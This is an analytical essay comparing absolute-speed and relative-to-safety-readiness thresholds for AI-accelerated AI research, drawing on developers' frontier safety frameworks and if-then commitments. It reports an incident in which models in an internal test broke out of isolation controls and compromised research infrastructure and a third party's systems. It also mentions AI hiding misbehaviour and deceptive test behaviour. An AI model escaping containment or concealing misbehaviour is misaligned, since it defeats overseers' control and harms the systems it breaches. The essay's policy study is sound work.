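# Should limits on AI-driven research acceleration track absolute speed or speed relative to safety readiness?

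## Two ways to draw a line for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and help interpret the results. If this speeds up AI progress, both useful and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Several companies have therefore set a limit in their safety policies on how much AI can speed up AI research before stronger precautions should follow. It is less clear what that limit should measure. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, the doubling may be dangerous in itself, or it may be dangerous only if safety work can't keep up. In the second case, a company whose safety work had also sped up would have less reason to stop than one advancing at the ordinary pace with its safety work stalled.

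By late 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold at a doubling. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. This evidence does not show whether Anthropic's safety work was keeping up.

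### Frameworks, thresholds and readiness

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which AI capabilities call for which precautions ("frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. These safeguards may be closer monitoring, tighter limits on use, further training to make the model behave as intended, or better protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

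For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards. This reasoning has the form of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches the threshold, the named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as the same kind of commitment, in which Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

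Research acceleration, meaning faster AI progress caused by AI doing part of the research and engineering, fits this scheme awkwardly. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what that person may do with the weapon. Faster research injures nobody directly, but it matters because of what it produces and how little time people have to prepare for the results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accordingly treats research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor", one that could reduce society's capacity to manage every other kind of AI risk. The designer of a threshold can therefore measure either the acceleration or the lack of preparation that makes it worrying, a choice that does not arise for weapons.

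*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from asking a model for hypotheses to handing the whole sequence to teams of artificial researchers. The paper's definition includes research on safety and security as well as research on capabilities. This matters because the same AI that speeds up the development of a more capable model might also speed up the development of methods to make that model safe.

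Safety readiness here means how far alignment, security, oversight and governance suffice for the capabilities that exist or are about to exist. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human control. Security prevents outsiders from accessing the models and the models from accessing anything they shouldn't. Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring the people in charge to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing what AI systems produce. A company may have the staff and tools for oversight but skip it to save time. Governance covers the rules and institutions around all of these, inside and outside companies.

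Safeguards that are adequate for this year's model may be useless for next year's, so it makes little sense to call a company "ready" without naming the capabilities it is ready for.

### Two thresholds, and two forms of the second

AI progress crosses an absolute-speed threshold when it reaches a stated multiple of a past rate, regardless of the state of safety work. It crosses a relative-speed threshold when AI capabilities outgrow safety readiness, however fast or slow that happens.

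The three largest Western developers all use thresholds based on absolute speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at a doubling, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at a fivefold speed-up over 2024, and Google refers to substantial acceleration over historical rates without giving a number. Yet the reasons the companies offer point towards a threshold based on speed relative to safety readiness. OpenAI says it fears that new risks could emerge so quickly that its existing oversight practices would be "insufficient to identify and mitigate" them. That risk depends on the capacity of oversight as well as the speed of research, but OpenAI's threshold measures only speed.

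Anthropic defines a doubled rate of AI progress as one year delivering what two years would have delivered before. In its example of a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. Because progress compounds, doubling that rate means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. On a scale where each equal step represents an equal multiplication, doubling the rate means climbing twice as many steps in a year.

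A good starting point for the relative threshold is a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which places AI systems along a single line from less to more capable. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation identifies where it ends, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before that point. A threshold in a safety policy is a tool for restraint, and in this model its effectiveness is limited by the quality of the risk evaluation that guides it.

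The model yields two different tests, which discussions of safety "keeping pace" tend to run together. A level test asks whether capability already exceeds what safety work covers. A rate test asks whether the margin between them is shrinking. Write C for the capability of the best existing system, S for the most capable system that safety work covers, and M for the margin, so that M = S − C. Then:

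- the level test trips when M is below zero;
- the rate test trips when C is growing faster than S;
- the absolute-speed threshold trips when the growth of C reaches some multiple k of its baseline rate.

The last line does not include S, so the absolute-speed threshold stays the same however good or bad safety work becomes. Neither relative test includes a baseline, so their results don't depend on whether today's pace is normal or unprecedented.

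Chan and colleagues propose a measurement for each form of the relative test. Their "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, is a level. They also want companies to track safety progress relative to capabilities progress, which is a rate.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that capability stands at 100 and that safety work covers systems up to 105. Capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and a policy sets its absolute-speed threshold at twice that, 20 points a year. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a scale for measuring them.

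In Case A, AI speeds up both capability and coverage. Over the year, capability gains 20 points to reach 120 and coverage gains 25 to reach 130, so the margin grows from 5 points to 10. Measured by coverage, the company is safer than when it started. But capability has advanced at twice the normal rate, which crosses the absolute-speed threshold while triggering neither relative test.

In Case B, capability gains its usual 10 points while coverage gains only 2, perhaps because the old methods have stopped working on the new models or the safety staff have left. The year ends with capability at 110 and coverage at 107. An absolute-speed threshold does not trip, because capability growth has not sped up. The rate test trips at once, since the margin is closing by 8 points a year. The level test trips when the original 5-point margin is gone, after seven and a half months.

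Two further cases complete the set.

| Capability gain | Coverage gain | Capability and coverage after a year | Absolute-speed threshold | Relative-speed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (10) | Keeps up (10) | 110 and 115 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Fast (20) | Keeps up (25), Case A | 120 and 130 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Normal (10) | Falls behind (2), Case B | 110 and 107 | Not crossed | Crossed |
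| Fast (20) | Falls behind (10) | 120 and 115 | Crossed | Crossed |

The bottom row is probably what most people picture when they worry about research acceleration. Safety work makes the same 10 points of progress that sufficed in the top row, but the company runs out of margin in six months because capability advances twice as fast. If safety work always advanced at a steady rate, an absolute-speed threshold would be a reasonable stand-in for a relative one. That stand-in fails when the pace of safety work also changes, and there are reasons to expect change in either direction. AI might speed up safety research, but as Chan and colleagues point out, safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

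The two relative tests can also disagree. Suppose a company has capability at 100 and coverage at 150, with capability gaining 10 points a year and coverage gaining 8. It fails the rate test, even though its margin would last 25 years. Now suppose another company has capability at 120 and coverage at 105, with capability gaining 10 points a year and coverage gaining 15. It passes the rate test because the gap is closing, even though it is running a system that its safety work does not cover. The rate test is therefore better used as an early warning for the level test than as a substitute for it.

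Events in 2026 loosely resembled both of the mixed cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This somewhat resembles Case A. But low risk in July doesn't show whether the margin was growing or shrinking, and risk can be low simply because models are not yet capable enough to do much damage.

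OpenAI's experience that summer was closer to Case B in one respect, because the company slowed down without having crossed any stated speed multiple. During an internal test, its models had broken out of the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said rapid internal progress added to the urgency, but the reason it gave for slowing was that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks, which is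 a relative-speed argument.

### What each test requires

An absolute-speed threshold needs a measure of progress and a baseline rate to compare it with. It usually also needs a way to attribute the change to AI, since a company can go faster by hiring people or buying more chips. In practice, the result depends heavily on the baseline. METR's estimate of roughly a doubling at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range. According to the forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's version has a different weakness, because it counts "generational" improvements between models without an operational definition of a generation. Still, these disputes are about how to measure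 a quantity that everyone agrees exists.

A relative-speed threshold needs a measure of readiness, but it is unclear even what to measure. In the illustration, coverage was a single number on the same scale as capability. Real safety work has several parts, and the least advanced part may set the limit. If a company's alignment methods would cope with a system at 130 but its security would fail at 110, its coverage is 110 for any purpose that depends on both. Governance complicates Case A in particular, because a 25-point gain in coverage would require courts, regulators and company boards to speed up along with the laboratories, and Chan and colleagues observe that human institutions may not do so. Carlsmith acknowledges that the one-dimensional picture is simplified, since capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and several developers may be advancing at once with different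 safety ranges.

There are candidate indicators of readiness, such as the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight systems catch in tests, but they do not by themselves show where to set a limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks, "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" The paper notes that Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its development work but has not proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits.

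The level test is the less demanding of the two relative tests because it needs only a yes-or-no answer. A developer could write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, and treat the lack of a convincing one as proof that capability has outrun coverage. Even this is some way off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases of the rigour found in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star". The rate test is more demanding because a yes in two successive years does not show whether the margin grew or shrank between them. A developer would have to measure how far its safety work exceeds what its models require, on a scale that stays fixed while both change.

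## Differential development and the first if-then policies, 2002 to 2024

The idea that protection should arrive before danger is older than any AI company's safety policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a general version in *Existential Risks* (2002), starting from doubts about bans. He argued that a ban on a feasible and profitable technology will probably be broken, at least when many independent powers could build the technology without rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, because a single breach could be fatal.

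On this view, people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The relevant measure is then differential progress, the rate of protective work compared with the rate of work that creates risk.

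Bostrom expected destructive nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) to be easier to make than a defence against it, which would leave a "period of vulnerability" between the two. He wanted superintelligence to come first, partly because it would speed up nanotechnology as a whole and so shorten that period. If the defence would otherwise arrive ten years after the weapon, a tenfold acceleration of both would leave one dangerous year instead of ten. A limit on absolute speed could prohibit this acceleration, even though Bostrom counted it as protection. The period shrinks this much only if work on the defence, including the slow process of deploying it everywhere, speeds up as much as work on the weapon.

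Bostrom also argued that if the weapon might still come before the defense, countries would have to restrict the spread of the underlying technology, by force if persuasion failed, until reliable countermeasures were in place. AI companies later promised similar temporary holds, with stated conditions for lifting them.

### Reordering and sorting technologies

Bostrom's argument against bans also applies to his alternative, because anyone who can evade a ban can evade a slowdown and has the same profit motive to do so. Bostrom claimed only that people have some power over the rate of development, and acknowledged that how much power depends on who "we" are. Technologies also depend on one another. A defence against hostile nanomachines would need advanced nanotechnology, so it could hardly be developed long before the ability to build the hostile machines.

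Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea as a principle for governments and others who shape innovation. They observed that responsible innovation efforts had mostly considered one technology at a time, whereas some technologies reduce the risks of others or replace them with something safer. They argued that governments should use these interactions by influencing the technologies' relative timing. As a precedent, they cited low-emission technology, which governments have deliberately brought forward.

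The clean energy precedent shows that reordering is possible, but it is a favorable case. Solar power competes with coal for the same customers, so a cheaper solar panel displaces the risky product by itself. A better method of detecting deception in an AI system does not displace the system and, if anything, makes it easier to sell. The shift to clean energy has also taken decades.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more optimistic form in *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023 (Buterin, 2023). He thought that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful, and he was uneasy about most arguments for slowing down. He emphasised accelerating technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filtering, rapid vaccines and secure operating systems. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive,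 decentralised or differential. Part of his argument is that where defence is easy, people have less need for a central authority with sweeping powers to protect them. Better vaccines, for example, reduce the pressure to police people who spread disease.

Any such programme depends on identifying which technologies are defensive, which is hard. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, but he also listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, arguing that people will have to face its dangers at some point regardless. Buterin conceded that any classification would be imperfect and that a technology may play different roles over different periods, but he compared "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful despite endless disputes about its edges. That reply seems fair for a philosophy about what to fund. It is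 weaker for a rule that must determine whether a company has to stop on a particular day, because much of AI research is hard to classify. For example, a coding agent that helps to build a more capable model can also help to build the software that monitors it.

In *d/acc* (2025), published fourteen months after his first essay, Buterin described a critique from people working on AI safety as the most compelling he had received. They argued that the world could concentrate on building defences if strong AI were half a century away, but that if human-level AI were three years away and superintelligence another three, there would not be enough time, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific strategy for doing this. He still thought slowdowns were unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he now favoured legal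 liability for harm and, if something stronger were needed, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

This concession affects the choice of threshold. A purely relative principle permits either slowing the danger or speeding up the protection, as long as the protection comes first. If protection takes a minimum amount of time that money and effort cannot shorten, the only way to ensure it comes first is to slow the danger.

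### Anthropic's safety levels

An individual company faces an easier version of both problems. It decides the order of its own projects, at least until competition forces it to change that order. It also doesn't have to sort all technology into protective and risky, because it can consider one dangerous ability at a time and decide what precautions it requires. The first frontier safety frameworks took this approach, though they didn't use Bostrom's term.

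Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that September. It created "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. These models showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

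Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures had to be ready before Anthropic trained or stored such a model, because thieves could misuse even a model the company never released. At Level 3, criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should succeed only at significant expense. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. They included tests that the model passed only if world-class experts tried and failed to extract dangerous help from it.

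Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay deployment, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford such a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in 2026.

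The verb "outstrips" compares two abilities without a figure for the speed of either. Anthropic's announcement of the policy presented this as an incentive, since solving the safety problems would "unlock further scaling". Because the levels measure risk against a baseline, Anthropic allowed in a footnote that a Level 3 model might later drop to Level 2, with its capabilities unchanged, if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic ruled out relaxing a level merely because a competitor's model had made the same dangerous information available.

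In Anthropic's policy, automated AI research appears only in the early guesses about Level 4. Anthropic was concerned there about theft of the model's weights, and the test was whether they would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Anthropic did not define the threshold as a multiple of past progress.

### OpenAI's scores after safeguards

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included safeguards in its measurement of risk. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. Every model would receive a score from "low" to "critical" in each, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its scores with safeguards were "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if those scores were "high" or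 lower.

For instance, a model that could help someone with introductory training in biology make a known weapon would be rated a "high" risk. OpenAI could release it only if refusals, monitoring and restricted access reduced the risk to "medium". Otherwise, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not sell it. Security requirements depended on the score without safeguards, because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals. OpenAI described the score after safeguards as the "net output" of its work on capabilities and safety, which is close to a definition of a limit relative to safety readiness.

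The limit on development also exempted safety work. When a model was too dangerous to develop further, OpenAI would stop work that made it more capable, but the halt "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". During a halt, OpenAI would be following, on a small scale, what Bostrom had recommended to the world. However, while under pressure to resume, it would still have to decide which experiments enhanced safety.

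OpenAI also gave a relative reason for worrying about automated research, although it based its threshold on what a model could do. It would rate a model "critical" if the model could do AI research with full autonomy, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency. OpenAI warned that such a model could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement, and that a burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

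In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the framework better than expected but vague in several places. He considered the "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy too high, and noted that the scheme relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit instead of gaming the metrics. A net score is particularly vulnerable to gaming because it is accurate only if the safeguards work as well against determined attackers as they do in tests, and overestimating them directly lowers the score. Four grades are also too coarse to reveal a trend, since a model line could stay at "medium" through several releases while its safeguards came closer to failing each time.

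Both limits were still in force in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI replaced them with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of models that reach its thresholds.

### Why an if-then commitment is a relative test

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on these promises in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explained them to a wider audience as "if-then commitments", a term he credited to another paper. Its main example was a model that could coach a malicious amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction. The model would cross the line if it gave an amateur with, say, a college education, $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in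 settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer unable to meet these conditions should not even keep the model, which in practice means pausing when warning signs appear.

Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this. People who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little beyond some testing. The same feature means the commitment does not depend on speed, as the following example with invented durations shows.

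Suppose a company with an if-then commitment expects its models to reach a capability threshold in 24 months and needs 18 months to build the required safeguards. The safeguards are ready six months early, so development never stops. If AI doubles the pace of capability research alone, the models reach the threshold after 12 months and the company has to wait six months for the safeguards. If AI doubles the pace of safety work as well, the safeguards take nine months and there is no wait, although capabilities are still advancing at twice the original rate. A limit on absolute speed set at a doubling would be triggered in both accelerated cases, while the if-then commitment would stop development only in the first, where the safeguards are late.

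In the notation used earlier, S (the most capable system that safety work covers) lies just below the first threshold whose safeguards are missing. Completing those safeguards moves S up to the next threshold. The developer promises to keep C, the capability of its best system, from passing S. This promise turns the level test into a rule, and to follow it the developer only has to know whether the safeguards or the capability arrived first.

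Speed does affect how hard the promise is to keep. The wait equals the time the safeguards take minus the time the capability takes. If capability research tripled in speed while safety work did not, the company would reach the threshold in eight months and then wait for ten. At the ordinary pace it would not have to wait at all. A long pause would be very hard on the company, particularly if competitors kept going. Karnofsky anticipated this pressure and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if someone who had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. Anthropic had reserved a similar exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe.

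### Order without duration

An if-then commitment requires safeguards to be ready before a threshold is crossed, but it doesn't specify how long before. Safeguards finished yesterday satisfy it as fully as safeguards that have been in use for a year, although nobody has had time to discover the flaws in the new ones. The commitment also provides no warning as the margin shrinks. A company could finish its safeguards a year early for one threshold and a week early for the next, and it would have met the commitment both times.

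The early policies dealt with this mainly through forecasting. OpenAI recognised that measures such as stronger security need lead time, and planned an internal roadmap for them. In one example scenario, a new prompting technique leads staff to project that a model will reach "critical" within six months, and the projection alone triggers the restrictions. That comes close to a rate test, though it depends on the forecast being accurate. Anthropic also promised to forecast capabilities before each training run, but said the forecasts were "not hard commitments".

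Karnofsky warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be mature enough to contain them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should release risk management practices early and improve them through use, as they do with AI products. This would help risk management develop faster, but companies learn from early releases partly by watching them fail. Failure is tolerable in a weak spam filter, but much less so in the containment of a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

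### Safeguards that nobody has specified

The comparison also needs a description of the safeguards. For biological weapons, a developer can at least specify that users must be unable to extract the instructions and thieves unable to take the model. Developers often had no such description for more advanced systems. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined, promising to define it before training a Level 3 model, and compared the approach to "building the airplane while flying it". In its announcement, the company warned that the eventual requirements might include methods researchers had not yet worked out, such as inspecting a model's internal workings to demonstrate that it would not behave catastrophically. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as Karnofsky observed, listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

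Anthropic's written policy was strict about undefined levels. If a model came close to the next level before the company had defined it, training would stop until the definition existed and the containment measures were working. But the same company writes the definition. When a pause is expensive, the easiest way to end it is to write a modest definition, and the safeguards are then ready before the model reaches that level because the company has required less of them. Anthropic required board approval for any change, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

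The forum essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI showed deceptive or apparently misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this or come close. The essay argues that companies should pause now because nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. A critic could reply that anyone can write a condition after it has already been met, and that deception in a laboratory test is some distance from catastrophe. Still, the essay identifies a real gap in if-then commitments, which do nothing if nobody wrote the condition in time, however far safety work has fallen behind.

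If-then commitments are especially hard to apply to research acceleration. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six capabilities that could deserve commitments in advance. But he had acknowledged that the method suits a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents. AI takes over research task by task, so there may be no single day on which the required safeguards become due.

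### Evaluation intervals and safety buffers

The commitment works only if the developer notices in time that a model has reached the threshold. Models can improve substantially between tests, and a large enough jump could take one past Level 3 to Level 4, for which Anthropic might not yet have written requirements. The early solution was to test often and to set the warning threshold below the level of real concern.

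Anthropic undertook to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold "safety buffer". If the dangerous level were 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests would give a warning at 100. In the worst case, a model would pass one test at 99 units and face the next at 396. That would still leave a margin of about 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4), so training could continue while staff completed the evaluation. For this to work, the buffer must be larger than the increase in compute between tests.

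If a model turned out to be close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. OpenAI chose to test more often, whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

The sixfold figure was much less exact than it looks. Anthropic's alarm for autonomy was set to go off when a model passed at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. The five examples included writing a simple program that spreads itself to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to create the buffer, but passing half of a handful of tasks does not correspond to any known gap in computing power. Dangerous abilities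 may also appear abruptly as computing power grows, in which case no fixed multiple is reliably safe.

Absolute speed also matters when a policy relies on a buffer, because a faster developer has less time between the warning and the danger. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's later example of a baseline year, the 1.5-fold margin lasts about ten weeks. At twice that rate of progress it lasts about five, and within a single large training run it may be shorter still. The developer can stop at the warning, but building the missing safeguards could take more than ten weeks.

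The three-month check implies a speed limit, although Anthropic never described it as one. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute rises about 1.7-fold in a quarter, well within the sixfold buffer. At twice that rate of progress, it rises threefold. Growth of more than about 1,300-fold a year, roughly 3.3 times the baseline rate of progress, would exceed the buffer within a quarter. If the company relied on the quarterly check alone, a model could then go from just below the alarm threshold to the dangerous level between two tests. The fourfold rule would trigger tests sooner, provided that somebody was measuring effective compute continuously and could interrupt the work to run them.

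## Speed multiples enter the developers' policies, 2024 to 2025

Most thresholds in the developers' first policies described dangerous abilities without mentioning speed. In May 2024 Google published version 1.0 of its framework, which included a level for models that could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, "e.g. improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X". Within a year Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted multiples of their own. The three companies chose different baselines and measured different things, so their multiples can't be compared without conversion.

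### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The acceleration would count as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024.

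Anthropic estimated that average from three factors. The computing power that developers used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and "post-training enhancements", such as fine-tuning and better prompting, were worth another threefold. The threshold follows from multiplying them:

- one baseline year: 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold growth;
- two baseline years: 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

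The rounding makes little difference, since 1,000-fold growth still equals 1.94 years of growth at the baseline rate. Effective compute doubles about every ten weeks at that rate and about every five weeks at the threshold.

Uncertainty in the inputs is a bigger problem. Anthropic called the threefold figure for post-training an "informal estimate" and said elsewhere in the same policy that it had no metric for estimating such improvements more precisely. If the true figure were twofold, a baseline year's progress would be about 24-fold and two years' progress about 550-fold, so the pace of AI progress could double without coming near the 1,000-fold mark.

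The numerical test is also looser than the description it is supposed to make precise. The description requires a model to cause the acceleration, whereas the test counts growth from any source, including a company buying far more chips. The test also tracks the world's most capable model, whoever built it, so Anthropic's own research could double in speed without meeting the test if another company's model stayed in the lead and improved at the usual rate. However, Anthropic could act on a projected increase, so it didn't have to wait a year for the evidence.

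In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy separated the two routes. Automating the work of an entry-level researcher became "AI R&D-4", and dramatic acceleration became "AI R&D-5". Version 2.2, from that May, kept both and used the same arithmetic.

### Google: from threefold to no number

In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google's framework replaced the threefold figure. A model would now reach the acceleration level if it could speed up AI development, or had already sped it up, enough to substantially accelerate AI progress ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020–2024 rates.

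When Google went from three to two, it may have changed what the limit measures much more than how strict it is. The first number covered only algorithms, while the second covered AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress leaves computing power's contribution unchanged. On Anthropic's three factors, that tripling would multiply the overall rate by about 1.6, or by about 2.2 if post-training improvements count as algorithmic.

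Version 3.0, in September 2025, dropped both the number and the years. Google's acceleration level now applied to a model that developers had used to speed up their work, making AI progress substantially faster than its "historical rates". Google had removed the reference to what a model could do, so the level covered only acceleration that had already happened. The company said it might judge how close it was to the level from information about its own research progress, as well as from tests of its models. That seems sensible, because a company can observe its own pace directly. But without a number, outsiders can't tell how much faster progress would have to be to count as substantial.

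Google also had a level for full automation in all three versions of its policy, and the cost condition became easier to meet. In 2024 a model had to automate the whole research process at "a fraction of human labor costs". In February 2025 its cost only had to be competitive with that of people using AI tools. By September the model had to be able to do the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

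### OpenAI: a fivefold speed-up that lasts

OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in April 2025, with two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This amount of help does not convert into a speed, because even ten thousand extra engineers would not make research ten times faster if they all had to wait for the same chips.

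"Critical" means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI identifies by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

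### The three triggers in one unit

Converting the triggers to years of baseline progress per calendar year makes them comparable. A value of 1 means AI is advancing at the same rate as in the baseline period.

| Policy | Baseline | Baseline years per calendar year | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | None stated | About 1.6 to 2.2, converted from 3 times algorithmic progress | The model only has to be capable of causing it |
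| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | 2018–2024 | 2 | Over one year, observed or projected |
| Google, February 2025 | 2020–2024 | About 2, as an example | The model can cause it or has done so |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2024 | 5 | Sustained for several months |
| Google, September 2025 | "Historical rates" | Not stated | It has already happened |

The conversion for Google's first version is rough because it uses Anthropic's growth figures. The baselines also differ, and the table can't correct for this. If progress in 2024 ran at 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's figure of 5 would be 7.5 in Anthropic's unit.

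Still, the gap between OpenAI and the others is too large for differences in baselines to explain. A company that doubled its speed would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. If Anthropic's 35-fold baseline also applied to 2024, a full year at OpenAI's threshold would multiply effective compute by more than 50 million (35 to the fifth power).

### What a company must do after crossing

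The latest trigger, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, comes with the most drastic response. If it is reached, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. At "High", the only requirement specific to self-improvement is stronger security.

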